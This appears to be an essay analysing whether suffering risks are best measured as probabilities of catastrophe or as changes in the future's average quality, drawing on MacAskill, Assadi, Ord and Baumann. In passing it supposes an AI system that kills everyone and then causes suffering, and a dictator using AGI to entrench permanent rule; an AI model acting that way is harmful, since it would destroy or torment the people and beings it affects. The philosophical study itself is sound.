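Any change in the average quality of a group of outcomes is a shift of probability among the outcomes in that group. How much of an action's benefit counts as a change in probability, and how much as a change in quality, therefore depends on how outcomes are grouped. The total benefit is the same however they are grouped, provided that the account leaves nothing out.

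(The agreement does assume that everyone uses the same probabilities and the same finite values, and judges actions by expected value, so it doesn't extend to lexical views or to Knutsson's ethics of risk.)

An action can also be valued without sorting outcomes into categories. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord draws a curve showing the value of humanity at each moment. The value of the whole future is the area under the curve, and the value of changing it is the area between the old curve and the new one. A hellish future would be a curve that dropped below zero and stayed there, and an action that made it milder would lift the curve towards zero. Area below the axis counts as negative, so the action's benefit can be measured without deciding whether the drop was a catastrophe.

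But even this method can leave out some suffering. In a discussion under *Existential risk, and an alternative framework*, MacAskill's comment on Ord's framework, a reader asked Ord about other sentient beings. Ord replied that he wanted the curve to measure only the value that humanity affects through its choices, so one might expect it to go to zero after extinction, which greatly simplifies the analysis. He recognised that the curve might not stay at zero if it included humanity's effects on all beings. A curve that stopped at zero would miss any suffering that an AI system caused after killing everyone. The two-part formula would miss it too, because it also gives the future after a catastrophe a value of 0.

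### When averages mislead

Because P and K summarise many futures, an action can seem to make the future worse without making any particular future worse. MacAskill and Trammell give an example of this, although they use it to make a different point.

Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. If it is well run, Flourishing is 19 per cent and the risk of an existential catastrophe is 2 per cent. If it is badly run, Flourishing is 1 per cent and the risk is 38 per cent. On average, Flourishing is 10 per cent and the risk is 20 per cent. Reducing the risk by one percentage point may therefore seem to be worth 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001.

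But most catastrophes happen in the badly run world. If somebody learned that they had prevented one, they should be 95 per cent confident that the world was badly run. The future they had saved would have an expected value of

0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.19 = 0.019,

so the one-point reduction in risk is worth only 0.00019, or about a fifth of what it seemed to be worth. MacAskill and Trammell conclude that this is a reason to give Surviving less priority, though they admit that other correlations could point the other way.

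Under MacAskill and Assadi's formula, the same action oddly has a negative trajectory impact. Futures without a catastrophe are more likely to come from the well-run world, so their average value is about 0.12 instead of 0.10. The existential impact of the action is therefore 0.01 × 0.12, or about 0.0012. The total gain is only 0.00019, so the trajectory impact must be about −0.0010. This figure could be misread as damage to civilisation, but it is negative only because the action saved some below-average futures, which lowered the average. A school can lower its average mark in the same way by persuading struggling pupils not to drop out.

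For s-risks, this means that F can fall without any extra suffering and rise without anyone being better off. For example, an event that turned some mediocre futures into extinctions could raise the average quality of the rest. Someone who works on the quality of the future should want to know which futures have changed, and how, before concluding that a higher average is an improvement.

### What makes a simplification good

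No one can list every way the future could go, so any usable model has to group outcomes, and we should choose between models by which grouping causes the fewest problems.

If a formula treats a group's average value as fixed, the outcomes in that group should have similar values. The two-part formula fixes the average value of catastrophes at 0, which is reasonable if they are all near-zero futures but not if they include futures worth −2. In the example, near-zero and hellish futures differ by 2, while near-zero and good futures differ by only 0.10. The probability view therefore leaves out a difference twenty times as large as the one it is designed to measure.

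The quality view groups together futures that differ even more in value, since the gap between hellish and good futures is 2.1. It still gives the right answer because F can change. S × F treats only the average value of the near-zero futures as fixed, and those futures are similar in value by definition.

MacAskill and Assadi say maxipok would follow from Dichotomy if two further assumptions were true. The first is that people can change the probability of catastrophe by a meaningful amount. The second is that moving outcomes within a cluster makes very little difference compared with moving them from the low-value cluster to the high-value one. If hellish futures belong to the low-value cluster, the second assumption is clearly false in the example. Whether it is false in reality depends on whether possible futures fall into groups of similar value.

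They also restate maxipok more precisely, as the claim that in the highest-stakes decisions about the long-term future, any action that is near-best overall is also close to near-best in existential impact. They suggest, for example, that "near-best" could mean achieving 90 per cent of the maximum possible impact, and "close to near-best" 88 per cent. If A, B and C were the only actions available and hellish futures counted as catastrophes, the claim would be false, because B and C would each achieve about 95 per cent of the maximum overall impact but none of the existential impact. It would still be false if hellish futures counted as survival, because all three actions would then get their value from trajectory impact.

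A second requirement is that typical actions change as few of the model's quantities as possible. The table shows which of these each action changes under the three classifications, where H is again the expected value given catastrophe.

| Action | Hellish futures count as survival | Hellish futures count as catastrophes | Hellish futures have their own category |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | F rises | P and H rise | Hellish futures become less likely and good ones more likely |
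| B | S falls and F rises | H rises | Hellish futures become less likely |
| C | F rises | H rises | Hellish futures become less bad |

For actions aimed at the hellish futures, a separate category is usually easiest. Action B changes one probability, and C changes one value. But this advantage disappears for an action that only makes survival more likely. Suppose disaster shelters raise the chance of survival from 0.80 to 0.81 without affecting what the survivors go on to do. In the S × F model, S rises by 0.01 and F doesn't change, so the gain is 0.01 × 0.07375, or about 0.0007. If the hellish futures have their own category, two probabilities change, because both good and hellish futures become slightly more likely. On the probability view, the shelters have a positive existential impact of about 0.0010 and a negative third term of about −0.0003. All three methods give the same total,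 but the S × F calculation takes only one step.

S × F seems best for comparing work on survival with work on everything else, and a separate category for comparing ways of reducing suffering.

MacAskill uses similar reasoning in *Existential risk, and an alternative framework*, where he objects that the term "existential risk" blurs the difference between changing how long civilisation lasts and changing its average value over that time. He thinks duration is probably close to all or nothing, since humanity is likely either to die out fairly soon or to survive for billions of years, so it makes sense to look only for drastic changes in duration. But average value could be anywhere from 100 per cent of the best possible to −100 per cent, and small changes to it could matter too.

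On this division, the description of action B depends on what the near-zero futures are like. If they are extinctions, B shortens civilisation's expected duration. If they are long-lasting civilisations with no value, B leaves duration unchanged and improves only quality. The gain is 0.010 in both cases.

A commenter on the forum version of *Against Maxipok* argued that maxipok should not be called "false", because it is a heuristic and should be judged by how often it gives good answers compared with other heuristics. By that standard, it does better in the example than its arithmetic suggests. Someone who counted hellish futures as catastrophes and followed maxipok would correctly choose A over B and C, even though they had overlooked more than 95 per cent of what A achieves.

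If the choice were between B and a small reduction in the risk of extinction, maxipok would favour the reduction, because B doesn't change the probability of catastrophe. But moving 0.001 of probability from near-zero futures to good ones is worth 0.0001, and B is worth a hundred times as much.

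## Whether the worst futures are a distinct group or the end of a continuum

The example in the previous section gave every hellish future the same value, −2, and had no futures between −2 and 0. If the real possibilities are like that, the probability of a suffering catastrophe is very useful, because people can easily agree on which futures count and multiplying their probability by 2 gives the expected badness.

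Suppose instead that there is a 2 per cent chance of a bad future, whose value is equally likely to be anything from 0 down to −2. The probability of catastrophe then depends on the cut-off chosen. It is 1 per cent with a cut-off of −1 and 1.5 per cent with a cut-off of −0.5. An action that made every bad future better by 0.1 would add 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002 to expected value. But only the futures between −1.1 and −1 would cross the −1 cut-off, and they account for a twentieth of the benefit. The average value of the future reflects the whole benefit, so the quality view describes this case better.

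In *Tobias Baumann, Avoiding the Worst*, a review of a book on s-risks, Rozas (2023) similarly notes that it is hard to say exactly when a possible future becomes an s-risk. Bostrom recognised that the concept of existential risk has the same limitation. In a comment that MacAskill and Assadi quote in *Beyond Existential Risk*, he says the concept is most useful when likely scenarios "fall relatively sharply into two distinct categories", very good and very bad, and less useful when there are many roughly equally plausible scenarios whose value varies continuously.

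### Dichotomy and futures below zero

MacAskill and Assadi turn Bostrom's condition into a precise claim, which they call Dichotomy, about the difference that intelligent life originating with humans makes to the value of the universe. According to Dichotomy, the probability distribution of this difference has two strong peaks, one at low or near-zero value and one at high positive value, with little probability between them, and no action can move outcomes outside these two clusters.

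Neither cluster is hellish, so Dichotomy in this form leaves little room for s-risks. Someone who thinks s-risks are a distinct group needs a third cluster, well below zero, with a gap above it. Hellish futures can matter a great deal even if they are very unlikely. A 0.1 per cent chance of a future worth −100 would hardly show on a graph of probabilities, but it would lower expected value by 0.1, which is more than all the good futures contributed in the previous section's example.

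A reader commenting on Forethought's summary of the paper proposed a weaker form of Dichotomy, in which most of the things that could lock humanity out of the best outcomes would leave it with less than 10 per cent of the value it could otherwise have had. This version is easier to believe, but "less than 10 per cent" covers everything from a dull future to universal torture, so it doesn't help settle whether the worst futures are a distinct group.

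MacAskill and Assadi consider and reject three defences of Dichotomy. These are mostly about how good the future could be, and they have quite different implications for how bad it could be.

### Convergence on the best societies

Bostrom suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best possible path over time. MacAskill and Assadi take this to mean that a civilisation good enough to achieve 1 per cent of the possible value would go on to achieve, say, 90 per cent. They compare this to gravity, where an object that comes close enough to a planet falls into orbit or hits it, and one that stays further out escapes.

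Their main reply is that an immortal dictator with total power could learn what is morally valuable and not care, or could deliberately avoid learning it to preserve existing preferences. Cultural evolution would not force such a dictator to change course, and people who understood these evolutionary pressures might be able to coordinate to resist them.

A more sophisticated argument for convergence is based on how spending changes as people get richer. Suppose a person's satisfaction is f(x) + g(y), where x is spending on themselves and y is spending on moral goals. If f levels off and g keeps rising linearly, an extremely rich person will eventually devote nearly all additional resources to moral goals, even if they care about them only slightly. MacAskill and Assadi answer that the satisfaction from some selfish desires, such as a wish to collect star systems, doesn't level off. People's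 moral goals may also be mistaken. For example, they might spend the wealth of galaxies on temples to their god.

The argument could also apply to malice. A person with a slight but unlimited desire to see their enemies punished would spend almost nothing on it today, but might spend an enormous amount once their other wants were satisfied. Convergence may therefore produce a cluster of terrible futures as well as a cluster of good ones.

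Another commenter argued that people who want to do whatever is right, rather than pursue a particular cause, would tend to agree once they had pooled their information. The commenter noted that this would make futures more alike regardless of what is actually good. If everyone wrongly agreed that digital minds cannot suffer, many civilisations could arrive at the same incidental s-risk. Convergence therefore gives some support to the idea that suffering catastrophes are a distinct group. The gravity analogy leaves out this kind of convergence because it assumes that civilisations which fall short drift towards zero.

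### Infernotopia

The second defence is that the best futures are fairly easy to reach because there is a limit to how good things can get. On one such theory, the value of an outcome always rises with total wellbeing but levels off below a ceiling. MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people at a time, all free and wonderfully happy, with little suffering among animals or digital minds. Intuitively, a guarantee of this future is at least as good as a 0.1 per cent chance of any other future, however good, with a 99.9 per cent chance of painless extinction. If that is right, most futures that avoid disaster might be close to the ceiling.

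The ceiling has to be low enough for most surviving civilisations to come near it, but high enough that the world isn't near it already. Another problem arises if the universe contains a huge number of other beings, because humanity's actions would then change the total only slightly, and over a small enough range a curve is almost a straight line. Someone who believed in the ceiling would then in practice act much like someone who didn't, except that they would care more about losses than gains.

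The theory faces a bigger problem with futures of negative value. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a "common-sense Infernotopia", in which the whole solar system's resources support a huge number of beings who live very long lives of excruciating suffering. A decision-maker can let this happen or use a new technology. With probability p, the technology brings civilisation to a painless end before the suffering begins. Otherwise it produces an Infernotopia with ten times as many victims.

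If ten times as many victims is ten times as bad, and the original Infernotopia is worth −1, then using the technology is worth −10 × (1 − p). This is better than −1 only if p is greater than 0.9. (The paper gives the condition as p less than 0.1, which seems to be a slip, since 1 − p, the chance of the larger Infernotopia, must be below 0.1.) MacAskill and Assadi think it is at least fairly plausible that badness grows in proportion to size, although they don't think a wonderful society becomes anything like ten times better when it is ten times bigger. Adding enough victims could make any Infernotopia twice as bad, so they conclude, in line with *Better Futures*, that value has no lower limit, even if it has an upper one.

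This undermines the defence of Dichotomy, because terrible futures could have any value from just below zero to the worst that the available resources allow, and there is no obvious reason for them to cluster. The best action might then be to make some very bad futures somewhat less bad. Forethought's summary describes the result as a distribution with "a long negative tail".

Human survival could also turn out to be bad in expectation. There are roughly 10²² star systems within reach. Let the common-sense utopia be worth 1, and assume that an Infernotopia in one star system is worth −1. A future that used every reachable star system for suffering would then be worth about −10²². If its probability is q, and the only alternative is the utopia, the expected value of survival is

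(1 − q) × 1 − q × 10²².

This is negative if q is greater than about 10⁻²², which is roughly the chance of getting 73 heads in a row with a fair coin. It is hard to see how anyone could be confident that q is lower than that.

The conclusion about human survival need not depend only on the tiny probability of a universe-wide hell, because smaller hells also add to the expected badness. Suppose the chance of a hell that covers at least n star systems is c/n, so that each tenfold increase in size makes it ten times less likely. Hells of between 1 and 10 star systems then add about 2.3c to the expected badness, and so does each further tenfold range up to 10²². The total is about 51c, so survival is bad in expectation if c, the chance of a hell covering at least one star system, is more than about 2 per cent. The largest hells would contribute most if the probability fell more slowly with size,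 and the smallest would if it fell faster.

A commenter on Forethought's summary doubted that the far future would contain many lives not worth living. If a life is not worth living when the person would rather die, people who are able to end their lives will not remain in that state. The commenter made an exception for suffering that someone creates deliberately to threaten altruists. If this is right, nearly all futures are worth at least zero and the exceptions have a single cause, so suffering catastrophes would be a distinct group. But the argument depends on the victims being able to end their lives. Animals on factory farms cannot do this, and anyone who ran digital minds could easily prevent them from doing it.

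### The best and worst uses of resources

The third defence of Dichotomy is that the best uses of resources might be far better than almost all others. MacAskill and Assadi use the word "valorium" for whatever produces the most value per unit of resources, such as the most efficient way of generating happiness if happiness is all that matters. On this view, a civilisation that made valorium would have an enormously good future, and any other future would be worth almost nothing in comparison. In their more precise version, uses of resources that are good but fall well short of the best produce, on average, less than a thousandth as much value per unit as near-best uses.

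MacAskill and Assadi find the evidence mixed on whether a few experiences far outstrip the rest, and they remain agnostic. In one survey, more than half of the respondents said that the most intense experience of their lives was at least twice as intense as the second most intense, which suggests that a few experiences might. But people's perception of light, sound and weight grows only with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and pleasant feelings may do the same. Most people also seem unwilling to give up ten years as good as the best moments of their lives for a 0.1 per cent chance of ten years of the best possible experience. Almost no possible arrangement of matter is a working car, yet General Motors makes working cars, so MacAskill and Assadi warn against inferring that most likely uses of resources are worthless because most possible ones are.

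Their precise version compares only uses of resources with positive value, so it leaves open whether the worst uses are far worse than ordinary bad ones, which would matter more for s-risks. If the most efficient torture produced a thousand times as much suffering per unit of resources as work that harms sentient beings by accident, agential s-risks could be a distinct group. A sadist who used all available resources for torture would then cause 100,000 times as much suffering as a careless civilisation that used 1 per cent of the same resources in harmful ways. MacAskill and Assadi do expect some extra probability at both extremes, because some people in the future may try to maximise the good, and a much smaller number may try to maximise the bad.

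Intense suffering may be easier to produce than intense happiness, at least in humans. MacAskill and Assadi suggest an evolutionary explanation. An animal can be killed within minutes and lose all its chances of reproducing, but nothing can improve those chances by as much in so short a time, so pain became the stronger signal. They infer that differently designed minds might be capable of joy as intense as the worst suffering. That would remove the asymmetry without making the worst suffering any milder.

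This seems to be the most promising argument for a separate cluster of hellish futures, but it assumes that the sadist controls everything. A sadist who controlled only a 100,000th of the resources would cause no more suffering than the careless civilisation, and sadists with larger shares would cause amounts between that and the worst case.

### When different groups divide up space

MacAskill and Assadi use the same point as a general argument against Dichotomy. If groups with different values divide up space, the future could achieve anything from almost none to all of the possible value, depending on how much of that space belongs to groups that produce valorium. Individuals may also split their resources between selfish and moral purposes. If some groups produce bad things, and there is a limit on goodness but not on badness, the future as a whole could be anywhere from fairly good to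 almost as bad as possible.

A commenter argued that division might instead support Dichotomy if there were a vast number of groups. The differences between the groups would average out, so all surviving futures would have about the same value, and avoiding extinction before the division would matter most.

Which of them is right greatly affects how s-risks look. Suppose some number of groups share space equally, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of turning its territory into a hell. The future is worth 1 if every territory goes well and −1 if every territory becomes a hell.

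| Number of groups | Chance of at least one hell | Value of the future | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1 in 99% of cases, −1 in 1% | 0.98 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1 in 90.4% of cases, 0.8 in 9.1%, lower in 0.4% | 0.98 |
| 1,000,000 | Almost 100% | Almost certainly very close to 0.98 | 0.98 |

The expected amount of suffering is the same in each row. With a single group, there is a small risk of total disaster, which fits the probability view. With a million groups, vast suffering is practically certain, and it lowers the value of an otherwise excellent future by about 2 per cent. It would be odd to call this a risk, and the only way to reduce the suffering is to improve the quality of the future.

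In a world of many groups, halving each group's chance of creating a hell would almost certainly raise the value of the future from 0.98 to 0.99. People might achieve this by spreading better values before the groups separated, so the average may be easier to change than the commenter thought. The assumption of independence is more doubtful, because all the groups would descend from one civilisation. If they shared a false belief about which minds can suffer, many of them might create hells, and the future would then look more like the first row, however many groups there were.

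### Uncertainty about the distribution itself

Nobody knows which of these possibilities is correct. MacAskill and Assadi think this uncertainty counts against Dichotomy, because averaging a distribution that has two peaks with one that doesn't gives a distribution that is not sharply divided in two. The average might still be sharply divided if the best futures were far better in the worlds where Dichotomy is true. They find little reason to believe that, except on some ways of comparing moral theories. Those comparisons lead to fanaticism, because they would give even more influence to a theory on which the best things were a hundred times better still, and more again to each more extreme theory, without end.

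Averaging would also tend to fill in any gap between the worst futures and the rest. But part of the uncertainty is about moral weights rather than what might happen. A permanent torture state could be quite unlike any other likely future, even if people could not agree whether its value was −1 or −10. Its value would then be spread over a wide range, but its probability would still be a clear and useful quantity.

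The EA Forum post *S-risks, X-risks, and Ideal Futures* builds on Ord's framework to show how a person's priorities might follow from the probability distribution they assign to the future's total value. It graphs three distributions. In one, there is a significant chance of very bad futures, so the priority is to make them less likely or less severe, whatever the relative chances of extinction and a good future. In another, bad futures are very unlikely but good ones vary enormously, so turning moderately good futures into astronomically good ones may be worth more than preventing extinction. In the third, near-term extinction and a moderately good future both have high probabilities and there is almost no chance of anything extreme, so the priority is to prevent extinction.

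The last of these is close to Dichotomy. The post acknowledges that some of the disagreement is moral, and that its author knows of no particularly strong arguments for any one distribution. People seem to rely heavily on intuition when choosing between them. A commenter pointed out that a high risk of extinction does not by itself make extinction the priority, because what matters is how much people can do about it.

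The horizontal axis of these graphs uses something like a logarithmic scale in both directions from zero. This fits tiny and astronomical values on the same graph, but it can create peaks that are not there on an ordinary scale. For example, a wide bell curve centred on zero appears on this axis as two peaks, one for good futures and one for bad, with a dip between them. Anyone who draws their beliefs this way and sees a separate group of terrible futures should therefore check that the scale didn't create it.

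The quality view may have an even more serious problem. In *The unexpected value of the future*, Hayden Wilkinson argues that the evidence supports a distribution of future value with such heavy tails that its expected value is undefined. He compares it to the Cauchy distribution, which looks like a bell curve but has so much probability far from the centre that it has no average. If he is right, then F, the expected value of the future given survival, may not exist, at least without the extension of expected value theory that he proposes. The probability that the future is worse than some chosen cut-off would still exist, which is an advantage of the probability view. The average can be undefined only if there is no limit to how good or how bad the future could be, so the problem does not arise for anyone who is certain that humanity's resources are finite and limit both.

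### Whether a few worst cases dominate expected suffering

Even if the worst futures form a distinct group, they may not account for most of the suffering to expect. Suppose that 99 per cent of bad futures are worth −0.01 and 1 per cent are worth −10. The expected value of a bad future is

0.99 × (−0.01) + 0.01 × (−10) = −0.0099 − 0.1 = −0.1099,

and the worst 1 per cent carry about 91 per cent of the badness. If they are worth −0.1 instead of −10, they carry only about 9 per cent. There are two separate groups in both cases, but a person who worked only on the worse group would be ignoring most of the problem in the second.

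In *Arguments for and against a focus on s-risks* (2020), Baumann's case for making s-risks the main priority requires longtermism, a focus on suffering, and the separate assumption that preventing particularly bad outcomes is the most effective way to reduce expected suffering. His *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?* (2021) suggests several tests of whether the worst outcomes dominate. For example, they might be said to dominate if the worst 1 per cent account for more than half of expected suffering, or the worst 5 per cent for more than 80 per cent. Another test is a Gini coefficient of at least 0.75 (the coefficient measures inequality from 0 to 1); for comparison, the figure for global income is between 0.61 and 0.68.

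He thinks it is plausible that the amount of future suffering is the product of many independent factors, such as how much people cooperate and what values they hold. This would produce a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the amount follows a bell curve. How unequal the distribution is depends only on σ, the standard deviation of that logarithm. The table shows how much difference σ makes.

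| σ | Effect of one standard deviation | Gini coefficient | Share of the worst 1% | Share of the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 times the suffering | 0.52 | 9% | 26% |
| 2 | 7.4 times | 0.84 | 37% | 64% |
| 3 | 20 times | 0.97 | 75% | 91% |
| 4 | 55 times | 0.995 | 95% | 99% |

When σ is 2, the worst outcomes dominate by the Gini test but not by the other two. The worst 1 per cent of outcomes account for half of the total when σ is about 2.3, where one standard deviation multiplies the suffering by ten.

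A lognormal distribution is smooth and has only one peak, so the worst outcomes can account for most of the expected suffering without being a distinct group. The probability of a suffering catastrophe is then a poor guide to expected suffering, because it counts every outcome past the cut-off equally. If σ is 3 and the cut-off is the worst 1 per cent of outcomes, the worst 0.1 per cent account for 46 per cent of the expected suffering and the other catastrophes account for 29 per cent. Preventing an outcome in the worst 0.1 per cent is therefore, on average, about fifteen times as valuable as preventing one of the other catastrophes.

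Baumann looks for evidence in other kinds of harm. Deaths in wars seem to follow a heavy-tailed distribution, and researchers often model damage from natural disasters with similar distributions. It is less clear whether the worst crimes do more harm in total than the common ones, and police forces do not spend all their resources on murder. He concludes that common sense gives moderate support to a focus on worst cases.

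He is not convinced that future suffering is very different. Most futures may contain almost no suffering compared with the physical maximum, so some could be vastly worse than others. But deaths in wars also vary by many orders of magnitude. Threats could cause extreme suffering if carried out, though he thinks this is very unlikely to happen on a large scale. Even present-day suffering may not come mainly from one source. Factory farming is the obvious candidate, but fishing and insect farming might cause as much.

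Baumann's answer also depends on what one is uncertain about. If the universe might be vastly larger than it appears, nearly all the expected suffering may lie in the futures where it is, but that is little help in deciding what to do. He therefore prefers to compare how much suffering to expect from each possible state of the world at some later time, such as when civilisation has settled down. These amounts differ less, and he doubts that they span more than about six orders of magnitude. He recommends spending a significant share of resources on worst cases and the rest on other outcomes.

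The Center for Reducing Suffering's *On fat-tailed distributions and s-risks* adds that the worst 1 per cent may be a very mixed group. In 2007 the richest 1 per cent of Americans owned 35 per cent of the country's wealth, but there were about three million of them and they had made their money in many different ways. Word frequencies are even more unequal. In one large collection of American English, 135 words, or 0.27 per cent of the vocabulary, make up half the text. If sources of future suffering were distributed like this, preventing half of the suffering would still mean dealing with 135 different problems. The worst futures could therefore be far worse than ordinary ones and still have little in common with one another.

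### How weak the evidence is

Past harms are probably the most direct evidence about the tail, but they leave much room for disagreement. If the severity of disasters follows a Pareto distribution, which researchers often fit to deaths in wars, the Pareto index measures how quickly larger disasters become rarer. The worst 1 per cent of disasters would then cause 22 per cent of the harm if the index is 1.5, and 66 per cent if it is 1.1.

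Telling these apart would require a lot of data. With records of 50 large wars and a best estimate of 1.3, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the index would run from about 0.9 to 1.7. At the top of this range the worst wars do not dominate, and below 1 the average is infinite unless something limits the size of a war. Estimates for s-risks will be worse, because there are no recorded cases and a pattern among wars on one planet may not hold for civilisations that span many star systems.

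Other evidence might help answer parts of the question. Studies of how very rich people spend their money could show whether a desire for revenge fades with wealth or expands to use whatever money is available. Better measurements of pain could show whether deliberate torture is a few times or a thousand times worse than careless harm. But people living today are a small and possibly unrepresentative sample of the minds that could exist, so even good studies of them should change one's view of the worst futures only a little.

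## Whether astronomical suffering is fixed at one transition or builds up over time

Explaining how a terrible future would come about may be easier than estimating how likely each degree of badness is. The way it comes about matters for the classification because a catastrophe, in the ordinary sense, happens at a particular time. If one event would decide whether the future contains astronomical suffering, it is natural to aim at lowering the probability of that event. If the suffering would instead grow a little every year, there may be no such event, only a trend that people could slow or reverse.

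### Transition risk and state risk

Existential risk researchers already distinguish dangers by how they depend on time. According to the EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*, people face a state risk for as long as they stay in some condition, so the total risk grows with time. For example, a large asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A transition risk, or step risk, comes from moving into a new condition, and its size doesn't generally depend on how long the move takes. The entry credits the distinction to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and gives AI as perhaps the clearest example of a transition risk.

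Most natural dangers are state risks, and so are some human-made ones. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) classes nuclear war as a state risk and cites an estimate from Ord's book *The Precipice* that it has about a 1 in 1,000 chance per century of causing an existential catastrophe. If that rate never changed, the total chance would be about 1 per cent over a thousand years and 63 per cent over a hundred thousand. A transition risk of 1 per cent would stay at 1 per cent however long humanity lasted afterwards.

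Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, use a single formula for both kinds. If A is the level of technology, Ȧ is the speed at which it rises, and safety policy stays the same, the chance of catastrophe per unit of time is

δ = δ̄ × A^α × Ȧ^ζ.

Here δ̄ sets the overall level of danger, α determines how the danger changes as technology advances, and ζ determines how much the danger depends on the speed of change. If ζ is 0, speed is irrelevant and the formula describes a pure state risk.

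Suppose a society moves through some range of technology twice as fast. The danger per year is multiplied by 2^ζ, but the society spends half as long in that range, so the cumulative risk is multiplied by 2^(ζ − 1). It halves if ζ is 0, stays the same if ζ is 1, and doubles if ζ is 2. The case where ζ is 1 is like Russian roulette, where the danger depends on how many times someone pulls the trigger, not how quickly.

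Stopping altogether avoids further transition risk but leaves state risks in place. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The danger might then be lower than it is today, but people would have to live through the twentieth century's nuclear standoffs again. If the world were reset enough times, one of those standoffs would presumably end in catastrophe.

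By "catastrophe" they mean human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare, so their paper is not about torment. The formula works equally well for a suffering catastrophe if that catastrophe is an event. In a state risk, the probability accumulates over time, but the catastrophe itself still begins on a particular day. A war that could break out in any year is therefore a state risk, whereas an industry that harms more beings each year is a harm that has already begun. The probability view can deal with state risks as easily as with transition risks, but gradual harm is difficult for it.

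### Influence after technological maturity

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom gives a reason to think that one transition matters far more than anything else. He argues that people today can affect what happens after technological maturity only by making sure that humanity reaches it, and does so with the best possible prospects. He concludes that, in practice, nobody needs to worry about subsequent ruination, in which a mature civilisation starts well but later loses its prospects.

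People alive now can help prevent a hell that begins a million years after civilisation reaches maturity only if its likelihood depends on how civilisation gets there. The same is true of any other suffering in the mature future. This supports the probability view, because it replaces an endless series of future dangers with one period in which to avoid them.

But Bostrom's argument is about when present influence ends, and it doesn't follow that the outcome is all or nothing, because prospects can be better or worse by degrees. Suppose one set of institutions at maturity would leave a one-in-a-billion chance each year of sliding into permanent torment, and another would leave a one-in-ten-billion chance. Over a billion years, the chance of torment is about 63 per cent with the first set and 9.5 per cent with the second. The catastrophe might happen hundreds of millions of years after the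 choice of institutions, and the people living in that civilisation would face it as a state risk.

The transition to maturity could also take anything from years to millennia. Still, Bostrom seems to expect the creation of advanced AI to stand out. *Superintelligence 27*, an online discussion of his book, reports that he considers the state risks of waiting without advanced AI to be low compared with the step risk of creating it.

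He also thinks ruin after maturity may be unlikely, partly because no disaster on one planet could destroy a civilisation with many self-sustaining colonies, and partly because a mature civilisation would be good at foreseeing danger. These reasons are less reassuring about suffering than about extinction, because each colony is another place where someone could mistreat sentient beings, and foresight protects the victims only if those in power care about them.

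### How each kind of s-risk would begin

In *A typology of s-risks*, Baumann (2018) divides s-risks into incidental, agential and natural ones, according to the mechanism that produces the suffering. This makes his typology useful for asking whether that suffering would have a clear beginning. He describes his scenarios as informed guesses and warns that together they might account for only a small fraction of s-risks, since a medieval scholar could hardly have anticipated the atomic bomb. So examples can show how some mechanisms would work, but not what share of all s-risks would begin suddenly.

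A permanent dictatorship is an agential s-risk if the ruler wants to cause suffering. Baumann lists sadism, hatred of other groups and a desire for vengeance as possible motives, and thinks that malevolent traits in powerful people make all agential s-risks worse. The ruler would seize power, remove anyone who could end their rule, and then mistreat others on a scale that only advanced technology allows.

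A dictatorship may become permanent long after the coup that began it. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi describe a dictator who at first secures power for ten years. In that time he finds a way to rule for another twenty, during which he obtains artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities or better), which lets him rule indefinitely. The chance of a permanent dictatorship might be put at 1 per cent before the coup, 10 per cent after it, 40 per cent after the extension and nearly 100 per cent once AI systems enforce his rule. Each jump comes from an event that somebody could try to prevent, so the probability view fits well, although the choice of which event to call the catastrophe is a little arbitrary.

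The severity of the suffering is still open. MacAskill and Assadi point out that the value of a society under a permanently stable dictator could range from the worst possible to the best possible, depending on what the dictator wanted. Of two dictators who took power on the same day, one might torment a few thousand enemies and the other might torment everyone.

**Threats between powerful agents** have the clearest beginning. In an escalating conflict, one side might try to make the other yield by threatening to bring about what it most wants to avoid. If the other side refuses, the first may carry out the threat to make its future threats credible. The career advice organisation 80,000 Hours also lists "negative-sum strategic interactions", conflicts in which the losses exceed the gains, as a cause of agential s-risks.

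As long as the agents remain both powerful and hostile, there is a state risk that someone will carry out a threat, and a binding peace could end that risk. The suffering would begin when the threat was carried out. However, if the punishment ended after a century, it would be too short-lived to count as an existential catastrophe, like the tortures of Greaves's sadist, even if it began suddenly.

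**Neglected digital minds** are an incidental s-risk, and it is much harder to find a clear point at which their suffering would begin. As in Daniel's paperclip example, someone might create them to run simulations or to use something like pain as a learning signal. Baumann adds that people might want such minds for entertainment, as crowds once wanted gladiators.

Vast suffering could build up without anyone deciding that the world should contain it. Factory farming is the nearest precedent, and nobody could name the day it became a moral disaster. If the number of suffering digital minds grew by 10 per cent a year, their total suffering would eventually meet a given definition of astronomical. But the year in which it first did so would contain only 10 per cent more suffering than the year before, and delaying the crossing by a year would achieve almost nothing if the growth then continued.

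Wild animal suffering on other planets could be either a natural or an incidental s-risk in Baumann's typology. He would call it incidental if humans had brought the animals there, for instance while making a planet habitable. The suffering would then begin separately on each planet, so a civilisation that seeded a thousand planets over ten thousand years would start it a thousand times. The first seeding might be decisive if life could then spread from planet to planet without help. Otherwise, total suffering would rise with each new planet.

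If animals are already suffering on distant planets, it is too late to prevent that suffering from starting. Baumann acknowledges that "risk" is then perhaps the wrong word, and uses it to mean the danger that people will fail to reduce the suffering when they could. He finds natural s-risks less worrying than other kinds, because there is no sign of alien life and he sees little reason to expect a new natural source of suffering on this scale. A failure to help does not happen at a single moment unless somebody makes it permanent, for example by adopting an unchangeable rule against interfering with nature.

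The agential examples therefore suit the probability view better than the incidental and natural ones do. Baumann leaves open which type accounts for most of the expected suffering, so this comparison cannot settle which view suits s-risks as a whole.

### Lock-in and the objection that effects wash out

Even harms that build up gradually could be tied roughly to one point in time if an event made them permanent. MacAskill and Assadi define lock-in as civilisation entering either a state it is extremely unlikely ever to leave or the basin of attraction of such a state, from which it would drift into the state itself. They think lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction.

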